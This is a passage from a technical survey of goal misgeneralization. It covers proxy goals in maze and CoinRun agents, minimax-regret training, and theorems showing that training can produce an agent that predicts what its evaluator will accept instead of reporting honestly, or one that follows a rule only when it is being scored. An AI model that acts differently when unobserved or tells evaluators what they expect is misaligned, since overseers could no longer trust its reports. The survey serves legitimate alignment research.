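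|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 66.1% | 12.4% | 21.5% |
| Agent World Model | 90.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| AutoGym, easier settings | 55.3% | 34.7% | 10.0% |
| AutoGym, harder settings | 51.0% | 10.0% | 39.0% |

Agent World Model can generate programs from scratch, but here it mostly produced tasks that the model could already do. AutoGym's harder settings greatly increased the share of hard tasks, but mainly by reducing the share of medium tasks, which some replay methods select, rather than easy ones. More of all these tasks would presumably be easy for newer models.

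Levels can also vary in ways other than difficulty. Li and colleagues conclude that methods for checking correctness are well established, while methods for measuring diversity, complexity and realism are still preliminary. A language model might write 1,000 mazes with different walls, colors and rules, yet nearly always put the cheese in the far corner because that seems a natural place for a goal. Every program could still compile, pass its solvability check and get through a novelty filter that compares texts. Someone would have to run the programs and record where the cheese is to notice the pattern.

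## How can the formalism express an ambiguous training goal?

When a language model writes the reward along with each level, the formal model contains no separate true goal to compare with what an agent has learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the comparison possible by taking the reward out of the environment. What remains is a *reward-free UMDP*:

⟨Θ, A, S, I, T⟩

Here I is the distribution over starting states in each level, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. A *goal* is a function R(s, a, s′) that assigns a reward to each step from state s to state s′ by action a. Since the levels don't include a reward, we can define two goals on the same levels.

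In the cheese maze, the true goal gives a reward of 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese, and the proxy goal gives a reward of 1 the first time the mouse enters the top-left corner. The state must record whether the mouse has already visited the corner, because the proxy reward depends on it. Training uses only the true goal, and we use the proxy goal to evaluate the resulting policy. We write V_true(π; θ) and V_proxy(π; θ) for a policy's value under each goal, and G_true(π; θ) for its regret under the true goal. Until the section on hidden levels, we assume the policy observes θ.

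### Which levels tell the goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by what perfect pursuit of the proxy can cost under the true goal:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that maximizes V_proxy there also maximizes V_true.
- A level is *C-distinguishing*, for a constant C ≥ 0, if some policy that maximizes V_proxy there has a G_true greater than C.

This example uses three levels on the 13-by-13 grid, with γ = 0.99. The mouse starts at row 6, column 6, ten steps from the corner. The only walls are those listed in the table.

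| Position of the cheese | Best true value | True value of going to the corner and staying | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | 0.914 | 0.914 | non-distinguishing |
| At row 10, column 10 | 0.932 | 0 | distinguishing |
| At row 10, column 10, walled in | 0 | 0 | non-distinguishing |

When the cheese is in the open at row 10, the mouse can lose the full 0.932 by staying in the corner. If walls surround that cheese, every policy scores 0, so going to the corner doesn't lower the mouse's score and training can't discourage it.

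A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly under the true goal, even if others do well. When the cheese is in the open, the mouse could visit the corner and then walk 18 steps to the cheese instead of staying in the corner. This policy is still optimal for the proxy goal, which rewards only the first visit to the corner, and it earns 0.99²⁷ ≈ 0.762 under the true goal. Training in this level would therefore penalize a mouse that stays in the corner much more than one that goes on to the cheese.

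These definitions treat the two goals asymmetrically. When the cheese is walled in, wandering around the middle of the grid is optimal for the true goal but not for the proxy, so swapping the goals would make that level distinguishing. The asymmetry makes sense because we want to know whether training penalizes pursuing the proxy.

With C = 0, every level belongs to exactly one class. A larger C leaves out levels where the possible loss is positive but small. For example, with γ = 0.99 and C = 0.5, a level whose cheese is 70 or more steps away belongs to neither class, because even the best policy scores less than 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.999 in their experiments, which makes any cheese within 128 steps worth at least 0.88, so no level of their maze is left out at C = 0.5.

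A large C does not necessarily mean harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that a shortfall from the optimum can't distinguish a disappointing result from a damaging one, so they compare an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. Suppose the best policy is worth 1 and another policy falls 0.5 short. The second policy is an improvement if having no agent is worth 0.3, but it makes things worse if having no agent is worth 0.8. In the maze, a mouse that stays in the corner scores 0, the same as having no mouse, so it misses an opportunity but does no harm.

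### A near-optimal policy that follows the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then describe a shift from training to deployment in which the total probability of C-distinguishing levels rises from α to β. All other levels are non-distinguishing in both settings. The shift is most worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Real training rarely finds an exact optimum, so they assume only that it finds some policy whose mean value is within ε of the best. They also assume that an episode's discounted reward always lies between 0 and 1. Their first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, some policy has all three of these properties:

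- Its mean true value in training is within ε of the best.
- Its mean proxy value in deployment is the highest possible.
- Its mean true value in deployment is more than βC below the best.

To prove this, we build the policy one level at a time, which we can do because the policy sees θ. In each C-distinguishing level, it follows a proxy-optimal plan that loses more than C under the true goal. By definition, at least one such plan exists. In every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal plan, which is also optimal for the true goal. All its losses therefore come from distinguishing levels, where it loses more than C but at most 1:

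Loss in training ≤ α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α ≤ ε

Loss in deployment > β × C + (1 − β) × 0 = βC

With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, C = 0.5 and β = 0.9, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the permitted 0.02, but more than 0.45 in deployment. If every distinguishing level is like the one with the cheese in the open at row 10, the policy loses about 0.009 in training and about 0.84 in deployment.

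The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. A mouse that always goes to the cheese also meets the training standard, with no loss. So does a mouse that goes to the cheese in the corner but wanders when the cheese is anywhere else, and so does one that heads for the bottom-right corner in those levels. The theorem doesn't determine which of these mice training produces. That depends on the learning algorithm's *inductive bias*, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of the theorem.

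Even a share α above ε does not guarantee safety, because the distinguishing levels in deployment may differ from those in training. A near-optimal policy's average loss is at most ε/α on the distinguishing levels in training, which is 0.2 when α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02. But if training only moves the cheese to squares next to the corner, a policy can collect it there and still ignore cheese on the far side of the maze.

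### What minimax regret guarantees

A designer can minimize worst-case regret instead of maximizing mean value under one distribution. In their second theorem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of that minimum has a true value within ε of the best under every deployment distribution on Θ.

The proof has three steps:

1. Because the policy sees θ, some policy is optimal in every level. Its regret is 0 everywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.
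2. A policy within ε of this minimum has a mean regret of at most ε under any level distribution, including the deployment distribution.
3. When the policy sees θ, its mean regret equals the best mean value minus its own mean value. It therefore falls at most ε short.

With ε = 0.02, the loss in deployment is at most 0.02, whereas the proxy-following policy could lose more than 0.45. The bound does not depend on α, β or C, and the designer does not need to know what the proxy is. The bound also applies to single levels, since a distribution can put all its probability on one. With the cheese eight steps away in the open, a mouse on a fixed route can take two extra steps, a loss of about 0.019, but three or more would exceed the bound.

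The same ε is much harder to achieve in the second theorem than in the first. A policy can come within 0.02 of the best mean value while failing in 1% of the levels, but to come within 0.02 of minimax regret, it must do well in all 5.3 × 10⁵⁴ levels of the cheese maze. The second proof is short because its premise already contains most of the conclusion, and the hard part is finding a policy that satisfies the premise.

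However, a designer who wants protection against every possible deployment distribution cannot settle for a weaker condition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best value under every distribution is within ε of minimax regret. This holds whatever training method produced the policy.

If the designer's search for bad levels is imperfect but still finds, for every policy, levels whose mean regret is within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. In the example, an η of 0.1 would raise the bound from 0.02 to 0.12. But a search that never moves the cheese out of the corner can miss a regret of 0.932, which leaves a bound that rules out almost nothing.

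The guarantee also requires that the designer can train in distinguishing levels after finding them, and that the reward is correct in those levels. If the reward is wrong there, as in the program that mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, minimax training can teach the wrong goal.

### When the agent cannot see the level

If θ is hidden, a single policy may be unable to do well in every level, and the first step of the proof fails. Let Φ again be the set of policies open to the agent, and define the *irreducible regret gap* as

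g = min over π of max over Λ of G_true(π; Λ) − min over π of G_true(π; Λ_deploy)

Both minima are taken over Φ, and a policy's regret is measured only against other policies in Φ. The first term is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve, and the second is the irreducible regret of the deployment distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of minimax regret has a true value within ε + g of the best in deployment.

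This bound is exact in the corridor with cheese two steps to the left or right. A mouse that tosses a fair coin to choose a direction has a regret of 0.139 in both levels, the lowest possible worst case. If the cheese is on the left 90% of the time in deployment, the irreducible regret there is 0.028, so g is about 0.111. The coin-tossing mouse scores 0.671 in deployment and a mouse that goes left first scores 0.782, which is also a difference of 0.111. The coin-tossing mouse loses value because it prepares for both positions of the cheese when one is much more common, not because it has adopted a wrong goal.

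When the gap is large, a minimax policy can also pursue a wrong goal. If Θ includes the two T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues, a mouse that stays in the corner in every cheese maze can still be a minimax policy, for the same reason as the earlier agent that failed every ordinary maze. In a deployment with only fully visible cheese mazes, g is then 1, so the bound doesn't rule anything out.

### When training has no distinguishing levels

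If α = 0, the condition α ≤ ε holds even when ε = 0. A policy can then be exactly optimal in training and still pursue the proxy in every level. Training longer or with a better optimizer can't rule out such a policy.

Minimax regret may still help, because it is defined over every level in Θ, not only those that the training distribution produces. A designer who can edit levels can move the cheese out of the corner even if the original generator never does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found in one experiment that such edits worked at α = 0. But if every level that the designer can reach before deployment is non-distinguishing, the corner-seeking mouse has no regret in any of them, so minimax regret can't exclude it either. For this case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest different assumptions, such as an agent that can recognize an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do.

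*Norms at a Price* (2026) describes a case in which nobody can produce the missing levels for training. It compares a system that always follows a rule with one that follows it only when someone is observing and scoring its behavior. We can model this by letting θ record whether the episode is scored. The two policies differ only in unscored episodes, but training on an episode requires scoring it. More varied training data would correct the mouse's habit of going to the corner, but here it only adds more scored episodes. The system's behavior in unscored episodes receives no training signal and depends on inductive bias alone.

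The argument holds only if the system can tell scored episodes from unscored ones. If they look identical to it, no policy can follow the rule in one kind and break it in the other. A designer could therefore try to hide the scoring, but this works only if nothing in the episode reveals it.

### The same ambiguity in a causal diagram

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines ambiguous goals without levels or steps. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, networks of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) defines the simplest kind, which has one decision variable for the agent's choice, one utility variable for what the agent should maximize, and chance variables for everything else. An arrow into the decision means the agent sees that variable before it chooses.

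We can draw the cheese maze this way by treating the layout and the cheese's position as chance variables, the mouse's whole route as one decision, and the reward as the utility. A change in circumstances is an *intervention*, which gives some variables new distributions. For example, one intervention might always put the cheese in the corner, and another might place it uniformly at random. Training covers only some of the possible interventions.

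A training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between two utility functions if both have exactly the same optimal policies under every intervention in training. For example, if the cheese is always in the corner during training, the environment is ambiguous between "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner".

Friedl and colleagues prove a general lemma about such environments. Suppose that training may output any agent that is optimal in training, and that under some new intervention, every policy that is optimal for the second utility function does very badly by the first. Then training may output an agent that pursues the second utility function under that intervention. The proof takes an agent that is optimal for the second utility function everywhere. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for the first throughout training, so training may output it.

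The definition is stricter than the proof needs. The proof requires only that every policy optimal for the proxy also be optimal for the true goal, which is how Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a non-distinguishing level. Suppose that in 1% of training mazes the cheese is away from the corner and walled in, so it can't be reached. Any route is then optimal for the true goal, but only some routes are optimal for the corner goal. The two goals no longer have the same optimal policies, so the environment is not ambiguous by the stricter definition, even though training still never penalizes the corner-seeker.

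Both definitions compare only optimal policies and ignore how the goals rank other policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies how much behavior reveals about the reward behind it, warns that two reward functions can have the same optimal policies but rank other policies very differently. For example, a small penalty for bumping into walls doesn't change the best routes through a solvable maze, but it lowers the score of a mouse that hits them. Training that stops early might then produce a different policy with the penalty than without it. When the cheese is in the corner, however, the cheese goal and the corner goal give the same reward at every step, so every policy gets the same score from both.

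### An evaluator who is right only in training

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about facts that the people asking can't observe. In one of their examples, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Every training label is right, but the agent later encounters code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. It may have learned to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say, since either policy would have earned full reward in training.

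An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable, while an *evaluation simulator* gives the answer it expects the evaluator to accept. The impossibility theorem has three conditions:

- The evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess.
- Its guesses are always right in training but sometimes wrong under some other intervention.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training.

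Such a method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof shows that training is ambiguous between rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator, and then applies the lemma. A companion theorem covers evaluators whose mistakes in training follow a pattern that the agent can learn. Under some technical conditions, every agent that is optimal in training with such an evaluator is an evaluation simulator.

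According to Friedl and colleagues' summary of the impossibility theorem, no training method that depends only on behavior can produce an honest agent with certainty. The words "with certainty" matter because a method counts as indifferent if, for all its developers know, it might output either agent. In practice it might produce honest agents every time because of an inductive bias that nobody has identified, and the theorem would still hold. Like the theorem about near-optimal policies, this theorem establishes a possibility but not its probability. It also doesn't show how much harm to expect, because the proof needs only one question that the evaluator gets wrong, however rarely anyone asks it.

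The conditions also suggest two ways to avoid the result. First, a method that examines an agent's internal workings could distinguish two agents that behave identically, and Friedl and colleagues call for research on this. Second, facts that were hidden from evaluators can become observable, which lets developers directly check answers they previously had to leave out of training. For example, astronomers had inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846 and corrected the calculation by one degree. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever become observable.

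### What each formalism represents

The two approaches include different parts of the problem.

| | Reward-free UMDP | Causal influence diagram |
|---|---|---|
| What can change | the level | the distribution of any chance variable |
| What training produces | one policy for all levels | a policy for each distribution |
| Evidence against the proxy in training | a share α of the levels | none |
| Quality of training | within ε of the best | exactly optimal |
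| Loss in deployment | more than βC | "very suboptimal", with no number |
| Source of the reward | assumed to be correct | an evaluator who may be wrong |
| The agent's beliefs | not represented | a second diagram |

The UMDP is better suited to the cheese maze, where a few training levels do contradict the proxy and the question is whether there are enough of them. Questions about honesty require distinguishing what is true, what the agent believes and what the evaluator believes, so the causal diagram suits them better.

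To express the code example as levels, we let θ contain a piece of code, whether it is correct, and the engineer's verdict. The true goal rewards correct answers, and the proxy goal rewards agreement with the engineer. The distinguishing levels are those in which the engineer makes a mistake that the agent can predict. In the cheese maze, the remedy was to find distinguishing levels and train on them. Here, the only reward available in those levels is based on the engineer's verdict. Under that reward, an honest agent has high regret and an evaluation simulator has none. A designer who searched for levels with high regret would therefore select code that the engineer misjudges, and training on it would teach an honest agent to repeat the engineer's mistakes.

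## What do agents learn when few training levels separate the goal from a proxy?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem establishes that a nearly optimal policy can follow the proxy goal when levels that separate it from the true goal are rare. We need experiments to find out whether training produces such a policy. The early experiments, from 2021 and 2022, mostly used training levels that never separated the two goals. Later experiments varied how often the levels separated them and how the designer chose levels for training.

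### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random spots, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this result as its example of goal misgeneralization.

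An agent that isn't pursuing the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. Agents that could see the coin missed it somewhat less often, so they may not have ignored it completely. A later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), also found only a small difference. Its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain even that gap, so a success rate near 60% is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing the coin.

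Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels largely prevented the failure, and larger shares helped more. They didn't test any share between 0 and 2%.

In the cheese maze experiment, the cheese's position during training varied within a square region at the upper right. Agents trained with larger regions behaved better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Cheese two squares from the corner contradicts "go to the corner", but it still fits "go to the upper right".

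### Inferring a goal from behavior

"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" predict the same behavior in an ordinary CoinRun level. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall to tell the two apart. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "run to the right".

The training method, PPO, also trains a *critic*, a part of the network that predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. So a single training run produced two different proxies, one in the part of the network that chooses moves and another in the critic.

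Langosco and colleagues also tried a formal criterion for goal misgeneralization, which compares two explanations of a path through a grid. In the first, an agent heads for a particular square, with occasional random moves. In the second, the path comes from a *device*, a fixed rule that reacts only to what is directly in front of it. The path's probability is averaged over all possible target squares for the agent explanation and over all possible rules for the device explanation. The behavior counts as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low but the path is more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

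The criterion worked as intended on a 20-by-20 grid. It assigned a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent to paths that led to the goal's old position, but only about 7% to paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. However, the researchers scripted these paths instead of taking them from trained networks, and they note that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

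Another approach is to train a policy that people can read. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which consist of if-then rules, and includes a case study on detecting goal misgeneralization. If a tree for the cheese maze never referred to the cheese's position, we would know before any test that the mouse couldn't be seeking the cheese. Neural networks can't be read this directly, so most researchers infer goals from behavior.

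### Failures without a moved object

Training can differ from testing in episode length rather than in the position of an object. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent earns reward for apples and loses reward when monsters catch it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. Agents trained on 25-step episodes met monsters almost all the time, so picking up shields was nearly always useful. In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed every monster early on, then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes also saw the monster-free stage, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

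In another grid world, the agent's own progress caused the shift. The agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first it chopped so slowly that chopping more was always better. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down the whole forest, then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave some trees standing. A designer who checked only the early experience would have had no evidence to distinguish "chop as fast as possible" from "chop sustainably".

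Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables and then work out a sum, so asking a question first was correct in every example. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns. With none, it still asked a pointless question, such as "What's 6?", before answering, although the prompt told it to give the answer once it knew every value.

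### Three mazes with an adjustable share of distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues adapted three of the earlier tasks so that they could control α, the share of distinguishing levels in training.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | cheese in the corner | cheese at a random square |
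| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish in separate places |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Cheese on a Dish ends when the mouse reaches either object, so a mouse that goes to the dish first gets nothing if the cheese is elsewhere. In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up one key. Collecting every key makes sense when there are only three keys, but wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests. The classification of levels in Keys and Chests is only approximate, because the best order depends on the layout.

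The researchers tried values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. They trained agents for 200 million steps in the two cheese environments and 400 million in Keys and Chests, then tested them in each environment on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. In Cheese in the Corner, about 7% of this generator's mazes have no route to the cheese.

### Three ways of choosing levels

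Domain randomization draws 256 new levels for each training update, so by a rough calculation a run of 200 million steps uses 1.6 million levels. At α = 0.00001, only about 16 of these would be distinguishing.

*Prioritized level replay* here stores 4,096 levels and scores them by estimated regret. In about two thirds of its cycles, it scores new levels without training the agent. In the rest, the agent trains on stored levels, so it learns only from levels that have passed the selection.

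ACCEL, the editing method, also makes 12 random edits to each level the agent has just trained on and scores the results in the same way. In the main experiments, edits to the corner maze could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting square, but they never moved the cheese. Editing therefore couldn't produce the first distinguishing level, but it could make many more once there was one to edit.

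All three methods used the same number of steps for learning. Replay and editing also ran extra episodes to score levels, so in the cheese environments they took about 80 minutes per run, compared with 40 for domain randomization.

### Two ways of estimating regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried replay and editing with two estimates of regret:

Exact: best possible return in the level − current average return

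Sampled: highest return the agent has ever had in the level − current average return

For the cheese mazes, the exact version needs only the length of the shortest path. For Keys and Chests, a program checks 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. The sampled version needs no such calculation.

Suppose the cheese is ten steps away and the mouse always goes to the corner. With the paper's discount factor of 0.999, the exact regret is 0.999⁹, or about 0.99. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in this level, its highest return is 0, so the sampled estimate of regret is also 0. The designer would then discard the level that the mouse most needs. If the mouse reached the cheese by chance in a single episode, on its sixtieth move, the estimate rises to about 0.94, which can be enough to keep the level in the buffer.

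### How many distinguishing levels were enough?

Agents trained with domain randomization scored lower on the test levels when distinguishing levels made up less than about 10% of the training levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or less than about 1% in Cheese on a Dish.

These agents had learned to do well in the usual kind of level, and in the test mazes they scored highly on the proxy reward, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues had never used in training. In Keys and Chests, the proxy was harder to define exactly, so the researchers counted the keys that each mouse carried. A mouse that carries more than three keys when there are only three chests is probably collecting too many.

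The number of different counterexamples can't by itself explain when training succeeds. In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization failed at a share of 1%, although a run would have included roughly 16,000 mazes from the distinguishing generator. In CoinRun, training succeeded with about 2,000 counterexamples, 2% of 100,000 levels.

Selecting levels by regret usually worked with fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with either replay or editing generalized correctly at a 1% share of distinguishing levels, whichever regret estimate was used, and some combinations worked at lower shares. Editing with exact regret did best, and worked in all three environments at every positive share tested. At the smallest positive share, the generator would have supplied only about 16 distinguishing levels during a run in a cheese environment. Replay with sampled regret was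 the weakest regret-based method overall.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that, in both cheese environments, the designer selected distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, as the theory of minimax regret predicts.

Moving the cheese around a single maze showed that a mouse could find it in most positions and still miss it in others. The maps of these failures come from only one of the eight training runs for each method, so we can't use them to judge how common the failures are.

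In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, agents trained on levels chosen for low reward instead of high regret did poorly even in ordinary levels. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were impossible to solve under most training distributions, compared with about 18% of the levels from the ordinary generator.

### When bad estimates make selection worse

In Keys and Chests, editing with sampled regret did worse than domain randomization. The designer did not favor distinguishing levels in this environment, and its extra freedom to edit levels seems to have made the results worse than under replay.

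The cause appears to be the regret estimate. Reaching the cheese once by luck reveals most of the return available in a cheese maze, but a mouse is unlikely to open all three chests quickly by luck. Suppose it opens one chest on average and has never opened more than two. Ignoring the discount, its true regret is 2, but the sampled estimate is only 1. In a level with ten chests, the same mouse might open two on average and three at best, so its true and estimated regret are both 1. A designer using the sampled estimate would have no reason to prefer the first level, where the mouse has more room to improve.

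Editing worked well in the same environment when it used exact regret, so the failure isn't evidence against minimax regret as an objective. But it matters for anyone who wants to use that objective on a task too complicated to solve in advance. The tasks whose best score is hardest to calculate may also be those where an agent is least likely to reach that score by chance.

### Creating levels that the generator never produces

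The main experiments restricted editing on purpose. In further experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four sets of edits, which work as follows in Cheese in the Corner.

| What the edits do to the cheese | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave it where it is | best of the three restricted versions |
| Place it at random with probability α, otherwise in the corner | worse |
| Leave it alone in about 35% of cases, otherwise place it as in the row above | in between |
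| Always place it at random | finds distinguishing levels even at α = 0 |

The version in the second row can create a distinguishing level from an ordinary one, but it tends to lose the distinguishing levels it already has. If α is 0.001, an edited copy of one of these mazes has the cheese back in the corner 999 times in 1,000.

Unrestricted edits filled the buffer with distinguishing levels whichever estimate of regret the designer used. They also worked at α = 0, which is the clearest evidence that the levels a designer can reach within Θ can matter more than the original level distribution. A designer can use such edits without specifically suspecting that the corner is a proxy, but must let the edits change the cheese's position.

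### What else changes the threshold

More training helps a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of training levels separated the goal from the proxy, domain randomization gradually stopped failing as training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. The extra computing time needed to score levels therefore can't explain the whole advantage of regret-based methods.

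What the agent learns also depends on how it observes the maze. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, the observation has one layer for the cheese but six identical layers for the dish, which the researchers added to make the dish easier to learn. With only one layer for each object, every method was fairly robust, even when the share of distinguishing levels was small. The extra copies made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. They changed neither the rewards nor which levels were distinguishing, so α alone can't determine what an agent will learn.

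The distinguishing levels can also be too similar to the usual ones. In another experiment, the researchers restricted the cheese in these levels to a region around the corner, then tested the mice with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization scored poorly at every region size tested. The regret-based methods selected more of the restricted levels, and mice trained with them sometimes generalized to the whole maze.

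### When training never separates the goals

If no training level distinguishes between several goals, an agent may still generalize in a regular way. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object such as a red cross. When this is the only object in the maze, "go to red things" and "go to crosses" earn the same reward. In a maze with a red diamond and a blue cross, the two goals lead to different objects.

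Twelve agents each trained on a different object, one for every combination of three colors and four shapes. Copies of these agents then trained for a second stage with one of eight red or black objects as the new goal. The two stages produced 108 agents, each with a different training history, or pipeline. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

Brown and Young tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a color and two shapes that had never been goals in training. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes in mazes containing both objects and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either.

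They summarized these choices with Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Each object gets a score, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that the agent picks one object over the other. This summary would fail for an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. But the agents were more consistent than training required. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favored object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

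Shape usually influenced the agents more than color, and crosses had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black, which was also the color of the walls, had the weakest effect.

Agents don't always follow shape over color, however. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Which feature an agent follows seems to depend on the specific colors and shapes and on how the network processes images.

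Agents also still valued the features of their first goal after the second stage of training, even when the second goal didn't share them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more, and learned to value the new goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the two stages could therefore change what an agent preferred.

### Predicting preferences from training

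Brown and Young built a simple model to predict these preferences from an agent's training history. It gives each object a value v based on its color and shape. When the agent can reach object a or object b, its probability of reaching a first is

exp(vₐ) / (exp(vₐ) + exp(v_b) + 1)

The 1 stands for reaching neither. The model simulates training by repeatedly adjusting ten hidden numbers so that the agent becomes more likely to reach its training goal. It stops when the goal's value reaches a limit. A matrix determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others.

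A simplified version shows how the main regularities could arise. Suppose the limit is 1, every feature's value starts at 0 and changes at the same rate, and an object's value is the sum of its two features' values. Training on a red cross gives 0.5 to "red" and 0.5 to "cross". If the next goal is a red diamond, it starts at 0.5 because it is red. Training then splits the remaining 0.5 equally between "red" and "diamond".

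| Feature | After the red cross | After the red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| cross | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| diamond | 0 | 0.25 |

The agent still prefers crosses to diamonds, although its latest goal was a diamond. If the stages were reversed, it would prefer diamonds. If the second goal had been a black diamond, it would have started from 0, so "diamond" would have gained 0.5.

To test the full model, Brown and Young added 190 agents whose training included other pipelines with a distractor, a second object that gave no reward. They fitted the model's 57 adjustable numbers to some pipelines and predicted the behavior of agents from the rest. The table gives the average prediction error, measured as KL divergence, where 0 is perfect.

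| Prediction based on | Error |
|---|---|
| equal chances for all outcomes | 0.368 |
| the last stage only | 0.207 |
| both stages, ignoring their order | 0.155 |
| both stages in order | 0.153 |

Knowing the whole history clearly helps, but knowing its order adds very little on average. The difference between the last two rows is smaller than the standard error of either. Order does matter in particular cases, but the model may not capture its effects well. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted agents with two stages much better than chance, with an error of 0.185 compared with 0.378 for chance.

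On the data used for fitting, the model correctly predicted the more popular object in 88% of pairs, again excluding near ties. Accuracy fell to 79% when the results were rescaled to ignore episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Part of the model's accuracy therefore comes from predicting whether an agent will reach either object.

Brown and Young trained only one agent per pipeline, all with the same learning algorithm and network design, so some of the preferences they found may be peculiar to that setup. Networks of this type tend to rely on shape when they classify images. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits colored shapes but may not suit more complicated goals.

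### What small grids can and can't show

In a grid world, researchers can move the cheese and leave everything else the same. They can set the share of levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, calculate the best possible score, and train hundreds of agents. These experiments therefore give good causal evidence that, for the agents tested, training can fail to correct a proxy goal when these levels are rare, and that choosing levels by regret can help correct it.

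These results don't give a safe percentage of levels that separate the goal from a proxy for other systems. The share that domain randomization needed differed by a factor of ten between two cheese mazes of the same size, and repeating the dish in the observation changed the result. The researchers also knew the likely proxy beforehand because they had designed the mazes around it. The reward was correct in every level, unlike in the earlier example of the engineer who misjudges code.

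The maze agents also started with random weights, whereas a language model usually goes through much other training before reinforcement learning. Brown and Young give this as a reason to study sequences of training stages, and even their small networks kept some of what they had learned earlier. Brown and Young could test every pair of 24 objects, but nobody has a comparable list of all the goals a language model might pursue.

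In the Gopher example, Shah and colleagues could find the revealing case by changing the number of unknown variables. For an agent that writes software or answers email, someone would first have to work out which features of its training tasks had always occurred together, then build tasks in which those features occur separately.

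## What does the formalism leave out about learned goals?

Building tasks to separate two features helps only if some level can separate them and the reward in that level is correct. An underspecified POMDP can't guarantee either. It also describes an agent only by its behavior, so it can't represent a goal behind that behavior or explain why training produced that behavior instead of another.

### Situations outside Θ

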